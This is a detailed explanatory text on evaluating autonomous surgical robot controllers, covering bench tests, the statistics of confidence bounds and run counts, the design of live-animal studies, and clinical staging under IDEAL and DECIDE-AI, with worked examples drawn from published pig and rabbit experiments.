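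The experiment left out much of what makes the operation difficult in a patient. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, though the robot also worked when red dye, which it had not seen in training, was in view. The organs came from butchers and, as far as Krieger's account shows, from healthy pigs, whereas surgeons mostly remove gallbladders that have stones or are inflamed. A person loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a nurse normally does.

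The wrist cameras are a more serious problem, because they are too bulky for the narrow ports used in keyhole surgery. Kim's team also tested a version without them, which comes closer to fitting inside a patient. On single tasks, it succeeded in seven of nine attempts: three of three for the first clip, two of three for the third clip, and two of three for cutting the duct. These are the results that Zbinden and colleagues compared with their video model.

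Under Mankins's wording, the experiment supports readiness level 4, or level 5 if the rater accepts a removed organ as a relevant environment for clipping and cutting.

### Suturing on silicone and pork

Krieger named live pigs as the next step. In 2026, he and several of the same researchers published more bench results, this time on suturing, as part of Nelson and colleagues' large data-sharing project. Their controller had to pick up a needle, hand it over, push it through a silicone pad, pull it out and tie a knot, without a restart between steps. All 20 attempts completed the pick-up and handover, 12 got the needle through the pad, and five finished the whole sequence. Three other controllers finished none of their 20 attempts.

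The team then tried the controller on pork belly with the skin on, where a complete suture took 29 steps. This time it tested each step separately, ten times. The average success rate was 64%, but the chance of completing a suture is lower because every step has to succeed. The two thread-cutting steps succeeded in only two and three attempts out of ten. If failures in those two steps are unrelated, the robot would complete a suture only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), even if every other step always worked.

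The silicone test could not have revealed this weakness because it ended with the knot. It was a good test for comparing controllers, and the team used exactly the same pad and needle positions for three of them. Testing whether a robot can finish a suture requires including the last step.

Nelson and colleagues add that their controller cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or patient movement. They consider its results well below what reliable autonomous use would require and call for animal studies before any use in people.

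### What eight successes in eight establish

Suppose a controller succeeds with probability *p* in every run and the runs are independent. The chance of eight successes in a row is then *p*⁸. A controller that fails three times in ten would get eight out of eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058), so eight successes cannot rule out a controller that fails only slightly less often.

The usual way to express this is a one-sided 95% lower bound. It is the value of *p* at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

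*p*⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69.

The gallbladder experiment thus shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the success rate on similar organs is above about 69%. The rate may well be 99%, but eight runs are too few to show that. Nelson and colleagues report two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end and lower the limit for eight out of eight to 0.025^(1/8), or 63%. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check whether each one uses one-sided or two-sided intervals.

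When some runs fail, the same reasoning applies, but the calculation has to add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one observed. For three successes in four, this means exactly three successes or all four:

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.25.

That is the lower bound for Yee and colleagues' test on live rabbits, in which the controller completed three of four operations. On silicone, the two-sided interval is 9% to 49% for the controller that completed five of 20 sutures, and 0 to 17% for a rival controller that completed none of 20. These intervals overlap, so the gap between the controllers could be much smaller than the observed 25 percentage points.

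### How many runs a low failure rate requires

A team that wants to claim a low failure rate can turn the calculation round. Let *q* be the highest failure rate it is willing to accept. A controller that fails at exactly this rate gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The test is long enough once this probability is no more than 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*).

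For *q* = 1%, the result is 298.1, so the team needs 299 runs without a failure. When *q* is small, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the same result, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*.

If the team wants to allow for one failure, it has to include the chance of exactly one. That failure could occur in any of the *n* runs, so the condition becomes:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ + *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

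No simple formula gives *n* here, but trying values in turn shows that at least 473 runs are needed. The table gives the number of runs needed for other failure rates, found the same way.

| Claim: the failure rate is below | Runs needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose its column before the test. Suppose it plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% would complete the first 299 runs without a failure 5.0% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it would fail once in those runs and not at all in the next 174. The total risk of passing it is therefore 7.6%, about 1.5 times the 5% the team would report.

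A good controller can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the rate the claim allows, gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹). One that fails in 0.1% of runs passes 74% of the time. A team should therefore attempt the 299-run test only if it believes its controller's failure rate is far below 1%. Otherwise, it should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

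Bench testing is valuable largely because it allows many runs. Robertshaw and colleagues cite a perforation rate of about 1% for thrombectomy by hand. To show that a robot stays below that rate, a team would need at least 299 operations, which is far too many for live pigs but feasible on a bench with a robot that runs overnight. However, a rigid phantom cannot perforate, and nobody yet knows which bench force corresponds to a perforation in a patient, so bench runs cannot yet establish a robot's perforation rate.

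### Long procedures

A small failure rate per step adds up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the procedure needs them all, the chance of completing it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 17 times:

0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84.

About one procedure in six would fail. The controller would complete 82% of the invented bowel joins, which take 20 stitches each. To complete 95%, it would need a success rate per stitch of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.7%.

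Counting steps instead of procedures does not make the evidence any stronger. The eight gallbladders involved 8 × 17 = 136 successful steps. If these are treated as independent runs, the lower bound on the success rate per step is 0.05^(1/136), or 97.8%. A procedure succeeds only if all 17 steps do, so its lower bound is 0.978^17, or 0.69, the same as before.

Recovery from mistakes affects the success rate much more. Suppose a step succeeds on the first try 90% of the time, and the robot notices and repairs nine misses in ten. The step's overall success rate is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. At that rate, 84% of 17-step procedures would succeed (0.99¹⁷), compared with 17% without repairs (0.9¹⁷). These rates are invented, but they show why Kim's team recorded so many recovery demonstrations. The calculation also assumes that a miss does no harm, which may be true of a missed grasp, since the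 robot can try again, but not of a duct cut in the wrong place.

### Many stitches in few animals

Suppose the team places 100 stitches in bowel from four pigs, 25 in each. If one pig has unusually thin bowel, the thread may cut through the tissue at many of its stitches, so results from the same pig tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when results from the same pig are no more alike than results from different pigs, and 1 when all stitches in a pig give the same result.

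To see how much information is lost, score each stitch 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. With *m* stitches in a pig, the variance of their total has *m* terms of σ², one for each stitch, and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of stitches. Together these make

*m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the stitches were independent, the total would have a variance of only *m*σ². The correlation multiplies it by the factor in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect. Different pigs are independent of each other, so the same factor applies to the whole experiment. The variance of an average shrinks in proportion to the number of independent results, so dividing the real number of stitches by the design effect gives the number of independent stitches that would be equally informative. For ρ = 0.2:

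100 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 100 / 5.8 ≈ 17.

If all 100 stitches succeeded, a team that ignored the correlation would claim a failure rate below 3%. With 17 independent stitches, the bound is about 16%. This bound is approximate and depends on the assumed correlation, ρ. The team cannot estimate ρ from a test in which nothing failed, so it has to take ρ from earlier tests or show the bound for several values.

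More stitches in the same four pigs would hardly help. With 50 in each, the equivalent number of independent stitches rises only from 17 to 18.5, and it can never exceed 4 / 0.2 = 20. Spreading the original 100 stitches over 20 pigs, five in each, raises it to 56. Bowel from an abattoir is cheap compared with a robot, so bench testing is the stage at which to use tissue from many animals.

Runs without animals also resemble one another when they share a silicone pad, a lamp or a worn instrument, so 299 runs in a single set-up mostly show that the controller works in that set-up.

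### What a bench report must state

Faragasso and Bonsignorio (2023), in *Reproducibility challenges in robotic surgery*, examined ten of the most cited experimental papers on surgical robots from the previous decade. They asked eight questions about each paper, including whether it states its assumptions and criteria, whether its measurements match those criteria, and whether another laboratory could repeat the work. A ninth question was whether the test resembled clinical use.

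The most cited paper described a two-armed robot that enters the body through a 12-millimetre hole. It showed the robot suturing and peeling a grape, but only in snapshots, and did not report the number of attempts, the time taken or who was at the controls. The unfolding test took place in the open rather than in a space like an abdomen. The next two papers, on the cables that move flexible instruments, had clear models and measurements but too little detail for others to rebuild the experiment. None of these robots depended on a learned controller. For a robot that does, readers would also need to know the software version and the training data.

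A report on a learned controller should therefore state at least the following:

- How many specimens the test used, from how many animals, and that none of them had contributed to training or to the choice of design. If the team picked the best of 31 designs on certain pieces of bowel, those pieces no longer count as unseen.
- The software version, and that nobody changed it during the test. Kim's team refined the upper layer of its controller with corrections gathered while the robot was running. This is a sensible way to train, but it has to stop before the runs that count.
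- Every run since the version was frozen, including those that the team stopped early, with the reason.
- Every takeover, and everything else that people did, such as loading clips, changing instruments or moving the camera.
- Failures by severity. A missed grasp that the robot repaired, a takeover before any damage, a torn edge and an unnoticed gap in the join need separate counts.
- The conditions in the training data, and separate results for conditions outside them. Nelson and colleagues did this with a new wound shape and different lighting, and their controller averaged 54% over the suturing tasks there, compared with about 73% in familiar conditions.
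- The state of the equipment, because worn cables and replaced cameras can change the results.
- The pass mark and the number of runs, both fixed in advance, with a confidence bound that allows for repeated runs on the same animal.

A report on the suturing controller might read as follows, with invented figures: "Version 1.4, unchanged throughout, attempted one 20-stitch join in bowel from each of 30 pigs, none used in training. The bowel moved as it would with breathing, and blood was visible. The controller finished 26 joins alone. The surgeon took over in the other four, three times before any damage and once after a stitch tore the bowel wall. In five further joins under dimmer light than in training, the controller finished two."

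A reader can work out from this that the success rate in the main test is probably above 72%, and that one tear in 30 joins is compatible with a true tear rate of up to 15%. The team can fix the poor performance in dim light or write a lighting limit into the intended use.

The four takeovers in the main test are the only evidence so far that a surgeon can stop the robot while the needle is in moving tissue. Even if all four succeeded, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. A better controller would provide even less evidence, because the surgeon would need to step in less often. The team should therefore have surgeons interrupt the robot on purpose, at moments they do not choose. If 59 such takeovers all succeed, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 fails.

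## Live-animal studies

In the invented example, version 2.1 of the suturing controller has passed its bench tests, and its makers plan to use it next in eight live pigs. The pig operations are meant to find failures that occur only in a living body, since eight more successes would add almost nothing to the evidence from hundreds of bench runs.

### What a living body adds

Breathing pushes the bowel back and forth, the heartbeat shakes tissue near large vessels, and the bowel contracts to move its contents along (peristalsis). *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an article on autonomous surgery, gives such movements as one reason researchers have concentrated on instruments and technical components. Other effects of living tissue appear more slowly, some only after the operation.

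| What the body adds | A failure it can cause | When the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing, heartbeat and peristalsis | The needle enters beside the planned point | During the stitch |
| Bleeding and clotting | A clot covers the edge that the tracking model follows | Within minutes |
| Swelling | The bowel wall no longer fits the suturing tool | During the operation |
| The gas that holds the abdomen open | Gas escapes around a moving instrument, and the tissue shifts | During the operation |
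| Blood supply to the cut edge | Tight stitches starve the edge, and the join leaks | After days |
| Healing | Scar tissue narrows the bowel | After weeks |

Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, tested the robot STAR on phantoms and in live pigs. STAR planned a line of stitches to join two ends of bowel, and an operator approved the plan. On phantom bowel that moved as if with breathing, STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. In four pigs, it did so for 66% of 86 stitches. The operator corrected the others by shifting the tool a few millimetres and repeating the stitch.

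Breathing probably explains little of this drop. STAR used a learned model to detect when the bowel was still, and the model was about as accurate on images from the live pigs (90%) as on phantoms (92%). The team attributes the drop to swelling that kept the tissue out of the tool's jaw, gas leaks, and differences in body size that made some of the bowel hard to reach. The phantom had none of these problems. The operators also supervised the live operations more closely and approved every firing of the needle, so they may have corrected stitches they would have accepted on a phantom.

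*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned robot controller that grasps the bowel where a surgeon points and holds it taut while the surgeon works. The controller was trained only on a phantom. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on the phantom and 12 of 15 on removed pig bowel. In live pigs, it sometimes failed to grasp the tissue. The team attributes this to the controller's lack of depth information, which seldom caused problems in the bench tests.

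### Designing the study

FDA's *General Considerations for Animal Studies Intended to Evaluate Medical Devices* (2023) covers animal studies of a device's safety, which may include how well it performs and handles. It applies only when no suitable alternative exists, so a manufacturer should be ready to explain why a bench test would not be enough. The earlier guidance, from 2010, covered only cardiovascular devices (Goodwin, *FDA Issues Guidance Document on Animal Studies*, 2023).

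Pigs are common in this research because many of their organs are close to human ones in size, though their anatomy differs in other ways. In *Autonomous Medical Needle Steering In Vivo* (2023), Kuntz, Emerson and colleagues steered a biopsy needle through pig lungs. They list several differences from human lungs, including a different pattern of airway branching and large blood vessels beside the main airways. They consider pig lungs harder than human lungs for this task, and their next step is to test in a human cadaver before trials in people. Cadaver studies can therefore be useful after live-animal studies as well as before them.

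Laboratory pigs are also usually young and healthy, while a patient who needs bowel surgery may have a bowel that is swollen or has a poor blood supply. Researchers can create some of these conditions in pigs. In *Comparison of quantitative laser speckle contrast and indocyanine green imaging*, a study of cameras that show blood flow, researchers clamped the arteries to a segment of bowel in three live pigs. The suturing team could use the same method to test whether its tracking model still follows the edge when the tissue turns dark.

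That imaging study was acute, which means the animals never woke from the anaesthetic. An acute study is enough to look for bleeding, tears and failed takeovers, and it spares the animal any pain afterwards. Assessing leaks and healing requires a survival study, in which the animal recovers under observation. The STAR pigs lived for a week after surgery, which is long enough to reveal early leaks but too short to show whether a scar will narrow the bowel. The suturing team should probably begin with acute operations and let animals recover only once the controller has stopped tearing tissue.

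A comparison group shows whether a poor result is due to the controller or to the operation itself. *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses* (Haney, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2023) used a randomised crossover, in which each participant works with both methods in random order. The suturing team could adapt this by having the controller sew one join and a surgeon another in the same pig, in random order. Differences between animals would then largely cancel out. However, each pig would have two wounds, so if it developed a fever, the team could not tell at first which join had caused it.

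Researchers should choose the outcome measures before the study begins. For a bowel join, these should include takeovers, torn tissue, operating time, leaks, the width of the healed bowel and the pressure at which the join bursts. People who don't know who sewed the join should assess as many of these as possible. Mazza's team did something similar on the bench, where two medical students and a surgical resident judged the final image of each run without knowing which controller had produced it.

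As in bench tests, the team must count animals, not stitches, as independent units. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of controllers for endoscopic robots, includes 231 attempts in pig windpipes but treats only the six windpipes as independent. This is necessary because performance can differ between animals. In the STAR results, the share of stitches that were right the first time ranged from 54% in one pig to 83% in another.

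If the results are meant for a regulator, the study should normally follow good laboratory practice, the legal rules for running and recording safety tests. These rules require a written protocol, a study director who is responsible for the whole study, independent quality checks and archived raw data. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Animal Studies to Evaluate Medical Devices*, the FDA guidance also covers staff credentials and study monitoring. For a supervised robot, the supervisor's credentials matter most. A surgeon who is new to the robot gives a more realistic test than an engineer who built its controller, because the engineer will recognise a bad stitch sooner.

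An ethics committee or public authority must approve the study before it starts. Reviewers generally ask whether the team could replace the animals with another method, use fewer of them, or cause them less suffering. A plan for testing a learned controller should therefore state when the surgeon will take over, when the team will stop using the controller for the day, and when a vet will euthanize an animal early.

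### What the experiments have found

The first learned controllers to perform several tasks in a live animal came from Long and colleagues in 2025. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025), the controllers learned in a simulator and then ran on a commercial surgical robot, the Sentire, without further training. They used only the endoscope images. The table compares this work with the other main experiments.

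| Study | Live animals | The robot's task | Done without takeover or correction | Complications | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | 4 pigs | Join two ends of bowel | 57 of 86 stitches | Two joins burst at low pressure in tests after a week | One pig sewn by hand |
| Kuntz and colleagues | 2 pigs | Steer a needle to a point in the lung | 3 of 3 insertions | None on scans after each insertion | Doctors, but only on removed lungs |
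| CUHK | A live animal | Pull tissue aside, pick up gauze, clip a vessel | All three tasks, with no count of attempts | Not stated | None stated |
| Mazza and colleagues | Pigs, number not stated | Grasp bowel and hold it taut | Two successful runs shown, no success rate | Not stated | None |
| Yee and colleagues | 4 rabbits | Remove the appendix, with a surgeon selecting each phase | 3 of 4 operations | None visible within a week | None |

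Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons in leak-free joins, but their pressure tests do not support this well. After a week of healing, two of STAR's four joins burst at 0.12 and 0.23 pounds per square inch. The other two withstood 1.2, as did the hand-sewn join. The team stopped at 1.2 to preserve the tissue for the microscope, so the stronger joins' limits are unknown. With only one hand-sewn join for comparison, the weak results could be due to the robot, those two pigs or chance. STAR also took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 by hand. Its stitches were more evenly spaced than the surgeons', but the team measured this on phantoms.

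The needle robot came within 1.8 to 3.5 millimetres of its targets, close enough for the smallest nodules that doctors want to sample, which are about 8 millimetres across. A doctor guided the endoscope through the airways and aimed the needle, and the robot then steered it 38 to 48 millimetres through the lung. The team paused the pig's breathing for about ten seconds at a time, and the robot advanced the needle 10 millimetres in each pause. Breath holds mostly avoid the problem of moving tissue rather than solve it, but doctors already use them for scans and radiotherapy, so the method could work in patients.

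Three good insertions are too few to rule out occasional misses. In the same team's tests on removed lungs, the robot's average error was 3.4 millimetres, compared with 13.1 for doctors using a standard technique, but two of its ten insertions missed by more than 8 millimetres. If one insertion in five missed by that much in live animals too, three in a row would still succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

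The rabbit operations are the strongest evidence so far for a learned controller in a living body, because the controller cut tissue with an electric current and the animals recovered. However, it was in charge for only 34, 17 and 15 seconds in three rabbits, just over a minute in total. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward position, and a safety limit on the joints stopped the arm before the controller could act. The surgeon then finished by hand. It is therefore fair to say that the whole system succeeded in three of four operations, although the controller completed every operation it began.

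Other teams have chosen tasks in which a mistake does less harm. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot held and aimed the camera in a live pig while surgeons handled the instruments. If the camera drifts, the surgeon briefly loses the view but can stop cutting. Camera control could reasonably be tested in people with less animal evidence than a suturing controller would need.

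### Judging the humanoid-robot operations

ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot led one of the July 2026 gallbladder operations with a surgeon assisting, and that two humanoids completed the other. One of the surgeons said that it "absolutely worked" as a proof of concept. A useful exercise for a rater is to decide whether the study, which appeared in *Nature*, would support a company's claim of level 6 for a learned controller that runs on the same humanoid.

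The readiness rating a live-animal study supports depends on who moved the instruments. In UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, surgeons moved them by teleoperation. The operations are evidence that the arms can hold and move surgical instruments well enough, that the machine fits beside an operating table, and that surgeons can work through it. On Mankins's scale, this might justify level 5 or 6 for the teleoperated hardware. No learned controller chose any of the surgical movements, so the company's controller stays at whatever level its own tests support.

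The study supports such a controller indirectly. A supervisor who takes over teleoperates the robot, and the pig operations show that surgeons can finish a gallbladder removal that way, though not that they can take control in the middle of a movement that a model has begun.

*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a smaller study, also tested only hardware. A vet who had practiced for 18 minutes in a simulator used a new console to free a pig's gallbladder, and the team completed the remaining steps by conventional means. The operation was interrupted, and the team left the interruption out of one of its measurements. The maker of a learned controller should report the cause and length of any such interruption, because a surgeon cannot take over through a console that is not working.

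### The case for fewer animals

The ethical argument for using fewer animals is that each one may suffer and will usually die for the study. The scientific argument is that animal studies are too small to measure how often something goes wrong. If all eight pigs in the invented study heal without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same calculation as for the eight gallbladders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between leak rates of 5% and 10%, a team comparing two methods would need about 435 pigs in each group. No committee should approve a study that large, and it would still only measure the leak rate in pigs.

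Bench tests can also catch many failures without sacrificing a live animal. Yee's team's phase-recognition model had already failed on a rabbit cadaver, where it typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds, so the surgeon selected the phases in the live operations from the start. Bench tests with enough starting positions could probably also have revealed the awkward arm position that ended the fourth operation.

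A bench test can only reproduce effects that the team has thought of. The STAR phantom moved with simulated breaths and the team disturbed the tissue during the test, yet a third of the stitches in pigs needed correction. Now that swelling is a known problem, a bench model could include it. Delayed leaks are harder to reproduce, since removed tissue doesn't heal. A learned controller may also need living tissue for training as well as testing. Yee's team used as many rabbits to record a surgeon's movements as to test the controller.

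Using too few animals can also be wasteful. Saeidi and colleagues limited the comparison to one pig sewn by hand, partly for ethical reasons, so their study cannot show whether STAR's joins are as strong as a surgeon's. Adding a hand-sewn join to each of the four STAR pigs would have given four comparisons with one fewer animal, though each pig would have had more surgery.

The best compromise is to use animals to discover types of failure and bench models to measure how often each type occurs. When a new problem appears in a pig, the team reproduces it in a bench model and takes those measurements before operating on another animal. Sharing data helps too. Yee's team published the recordings from its live rabbits, so another laboratory can train a controller on them without repeating the operations.

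### When to move on to people

Developers must freeze the software before operating on the last group of animals, and must then use the same version in patients. If the suturing team retrains the controller after the sixth of eight pigs because it pulled the thread too tight, only the last two pigs count as evidence for the new version. The team then needs further survival operations as well as repeated bench tests, because a change in thread tension affects blood supply and healing.

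Before the live operations, Yee's team set several limits that its controller had to meet on recordings not used in training. One allowed it to request the cutting current wrongly in at most 5% of cases, and another allowed it to miss a needed request in up to 30%. The looser limit for misses was sensible because a missed cut does less harm. The controller's error rates were 1.9% and 3.2%, respectively. However, versions trained on only a quarter as many recordings also passed, so the limits were probably too lenient to distinguish a good controller from a mediocre one.

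The surgeons who will supervise the first patients should already have practised taking over from the robot with the needle in living bowel. They can do most of their rehearsals on the bench, but live animals add blood, movement and some of the pressure of a real operation. The fourth rabbit shows that the team must also practise handing control from the surgeon to the robot. For every rehearsal, the team should record how long the surgeon needed, where the needle was, and whether the tissue was damaged.

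The team also needs a list of known failure types that states how the surgeon will notice each one and what to do about it. The team can test the list by writing it after the first four pigs and checking whether any new type of failure occurs in the other four. Even if none does, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a new type in the next operation is 53%. A failure that never occurred in the pigs may well occur in the first patients, so the surgeon must be able to finish the operation by hand whatever goes wrong.

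The team has to document the residual risk that remains after all these precautions, and someone with the authority to stop the project has to accept it. Few research teams prepare for this. Shahid and colleagues found explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations in fewer than 3% of the applied studies they reviewed. For version 2.1, the team would record that nobody has tested the controller on inflamed bowel, so the first study must exclude those patients. It would also record that the pig results cannot rule out a leak rate well above a surgeon's. A few more pigs wouldn't remove that uncertainty, but the team can have the surgeon test every join for leaks before closing the abdomen, and it can observe each patient long enough to catch a late leak.

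## Trials in people

All eight pigs in the invented study healed without a leak, and the makers of the suturing controller now want to use version 2.1 in patients. They can first run it during patients' operations without letting it move anything, then give it control in small steps.

### From silent running to supervised stitches

*Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) proposes that humanoid robots in surgery take on low-risk tasks before riskier ones. A controller added to an existing surgical robot can start without performing any task, because the robot's camera already films every operation. The thresholds in the table are invented.

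| Stage | What the controller does | What the team must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Computes each stitch while the surgeon sews; nobody in the room sees the result | In 30 operations, it follows the cut edge in 95% of the video and differs from the surgeon no more than a second surgeon does |
| Advice | Displays the next stitch; the surgeon sews | Surgeons reject poor suggestions, and the display does not slow or distract them |
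| One bounded step | Sews five stitches; the surgeon approves each one and watches it | No tears, no failed takeovers, no leaks within 30 days |
| Longer sequence | Sews all 20 stitches under continuous supervision | The last stitches are as good as the first, and patients do well enough to justify a comparative trial |

Silent running adds almost no risk, so the team can include patients it will exclude from the first trial, such as those with Crohn's disease. This lets the team find out whether the tracking model loses the edge of inflamed bowel before considering a wider intended use. The second surgeon is needed because a stitch rarely has one correct entry point. If two surgeons mark the same image 2 millimetres apart, a controller that differs from each of them by 2 millimetres is within the normal range of surgeons' choices.

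Once the surgeon can see the output, the main danger is that they follow a bad suggestion. Since the team can't insert wrong suggestions during a real operation, it can test for this by inserting them in recorded video and counting how many surgeons notice.

The controller's first stitches should be easy to see and cut out. For a robot with this much autonomy, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring task success, interventions, safety stops, and errors in force and path. It also recommends that reports distinguish routine confirmations from urgent rescues. If a surgeon approves 100 stitches and urgently takes control once, reporting only "101 interventions" hides the rescue, which is the most important event.

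### IDEAL and DECIDE-AI

Drug trials follow numbered phases, which suit surgery poorly. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains that results depend on the operator's skill, that developers keep changing a device after its first patients, and that surgeons and patients often have preferences too strong for random assignment. The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009, allows for these differences. Its stages are:

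- **Stage 0:** preclinical work.
- **Stage 1, idea:** the first patients. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* gives a single-digit number of highly selected people.
- **Stage 2a, development:** a few more selected patients, while the team refines the method.
- **Stage 2b, exploration:** larger groups in several hospitals, where surgeons learn the method and agree on what a trial should compare.
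- **Stage 3, assessment:** a comparison with standard treatment, randomised if possible.
- **Stage 4, long-term study:** surveillance in routine use.

*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) adapts these stages to robots, with guidance on the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system. According to the IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024), AI and growing autonomy make one-off evaluations obsolete, so evaluation has to continue as the device changes. Researchers also have to check claims that a robot is easier on the surgeon's body, measure how long surgeons take to learn to use it, and determine who is responsible for its errors. For the health system, they have to measure its cost and carbon footprint.

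For the suturing controller, the device evidence would include results for each software version. The clinician evidence would show how many joins it takes a surgeon to learn to supervise the controller well. Patients would report whether they had understood that a robot would sew their bowel under a surgeon's supervision, and the hospital would calculate the cost of an extra 20 minutes per join.

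The white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, from a US society of gastrointestinal surgeons, summarises the order of testing that Marcus and colleagues recommend for robots with AI. A team first examines the AI component on its own, then tests it in simulation, and then moves to the first patients, reporting the results according to DECIDE-AI. Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI in 2022 as a checklist for early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions. The items to report include the software version used, how users responded to its output, and any errors or harm.

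A surgeon can ignore a system's advice, but when a robot moves the needle, the movement has already affected the patient by the time the surgeon disagrees with it. A report on the suturing controller should therefore include the reason for each takeover and the details the team recorded in the rehearsals, in addition to the items on the checklist.

The IDEAL stages match some readiness scales much better than others. Silent running is stage 0 in the table because the controller has not yet affected a patient's treatment.

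| IDEAL stage | Ceylan and colleagues | Fleuren and colleagues | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 | Up to 7 |
| 1 and 2a | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2b | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7, or 8 once the regulator accepts the application |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot can be on sale long before its evaluation is finished. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms*, a review from December 2023, found most robots at IDEAL stages 0 to 2b. Only Intuitive's had been through every stage, after more than twenty years in use. A robot can therefore be at readiness level 9 under the Chinese standard while still at stage 2b under IDEAL.

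The number of patients is also a poor guide to an AI system's stage of development. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to AI in radiology and neurosurgery, points out that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past observations yet have no evidence from live use. It bases the stage on factors such as risk, the variety of hospitals, and whether the evaluation was retrospective, silent or live.

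IDEAL allows changes at stage 2a, which conflicts with the rule that developers freeze a learned controller before a test. The team can follow both by changing the software only between groups of patients. The team then repeats the bench tests on each new version and lists that version's patients separately in the report.

### Robots that have performed a step themselves

Vasey and colleagues' scoping review of research up to May 2022, *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (2023), found 129 studies, none of them in patients. All were at IDEAL stage 0, and only four involved live pigs. Robots that follow a plan had already been cutting tissue in patients for decades, and their trials are still useful to anyone designing a trial of a learned controller.

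*Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl et al., 2003) randomised 154 patients. The robot milled the thigh bone to a fixed plan drawn from a scan. In 13 of 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand. Of the other 61 patients in the robotic group, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Surgeons who reoperated on patients in the robotic group found a torn tendon beside the joint. The plan covered only the bone, so the robot could follow it accurately and still leave the patient worse off.

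The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, did better. The surgeon outlines the tissue on an ultrasound image and the robot moves the jet within that outline. In *WATER* (2018), Gilling and colleagues randomised 181 men to the water jet or standard surgery. Neither the men nor the staff who followed them up were told which treatment they had received. After six months, symptom scores had fallen by 16.9 points with the robot and 15.1 with standard surgery. Of the robot group, 26% had one of the complications the team had specified in advance, compared with 42% of the standard surgery group. The ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles, relies more on computer vision because it has to find each follicle on the scalp, though the doctor still sets the limits of the harvest.

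Dental robots also work from a plan. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes one that sets the position, angle and depth of each implant from a scan. During surgery, it tracks the patient's head with infrared cameras and adjusts the drilling in response to the measured force. In *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation*, a case series from August 2026, a robot called Yakebot placed 36 implants in six patients, on average within half a millimetre of the plan. No dentist had to switch to the conventional method.

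It is less clear whether patients notice such accuracy. *Robotic Surgical Systems in Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery* includes a retrospective comparison in 77 patients. A robot's mean angular error was 1.4 degrees, compared with 4.1 degrees for dentists guided by a navigation screen, but the patients' ratings did not differ. The reviewers judged the comparison's risk of bias to be serious.

Trials of blood-drawing robots have the largest numbers of participants. On 19 August 2026, the FDA authorised the Aletta as the first standalone robot to draw blood from the arm without hands-on help (FDA, 2026). The device finds a vein with near-infrared light and ultrasound, applies the tourniquet, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on the bandage. It inserts the needle only when the vein's size, depth and direction meet set criteria, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw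 robot authorized by FDA* (2026). The article does not attribute any of the movement to a learned controller.

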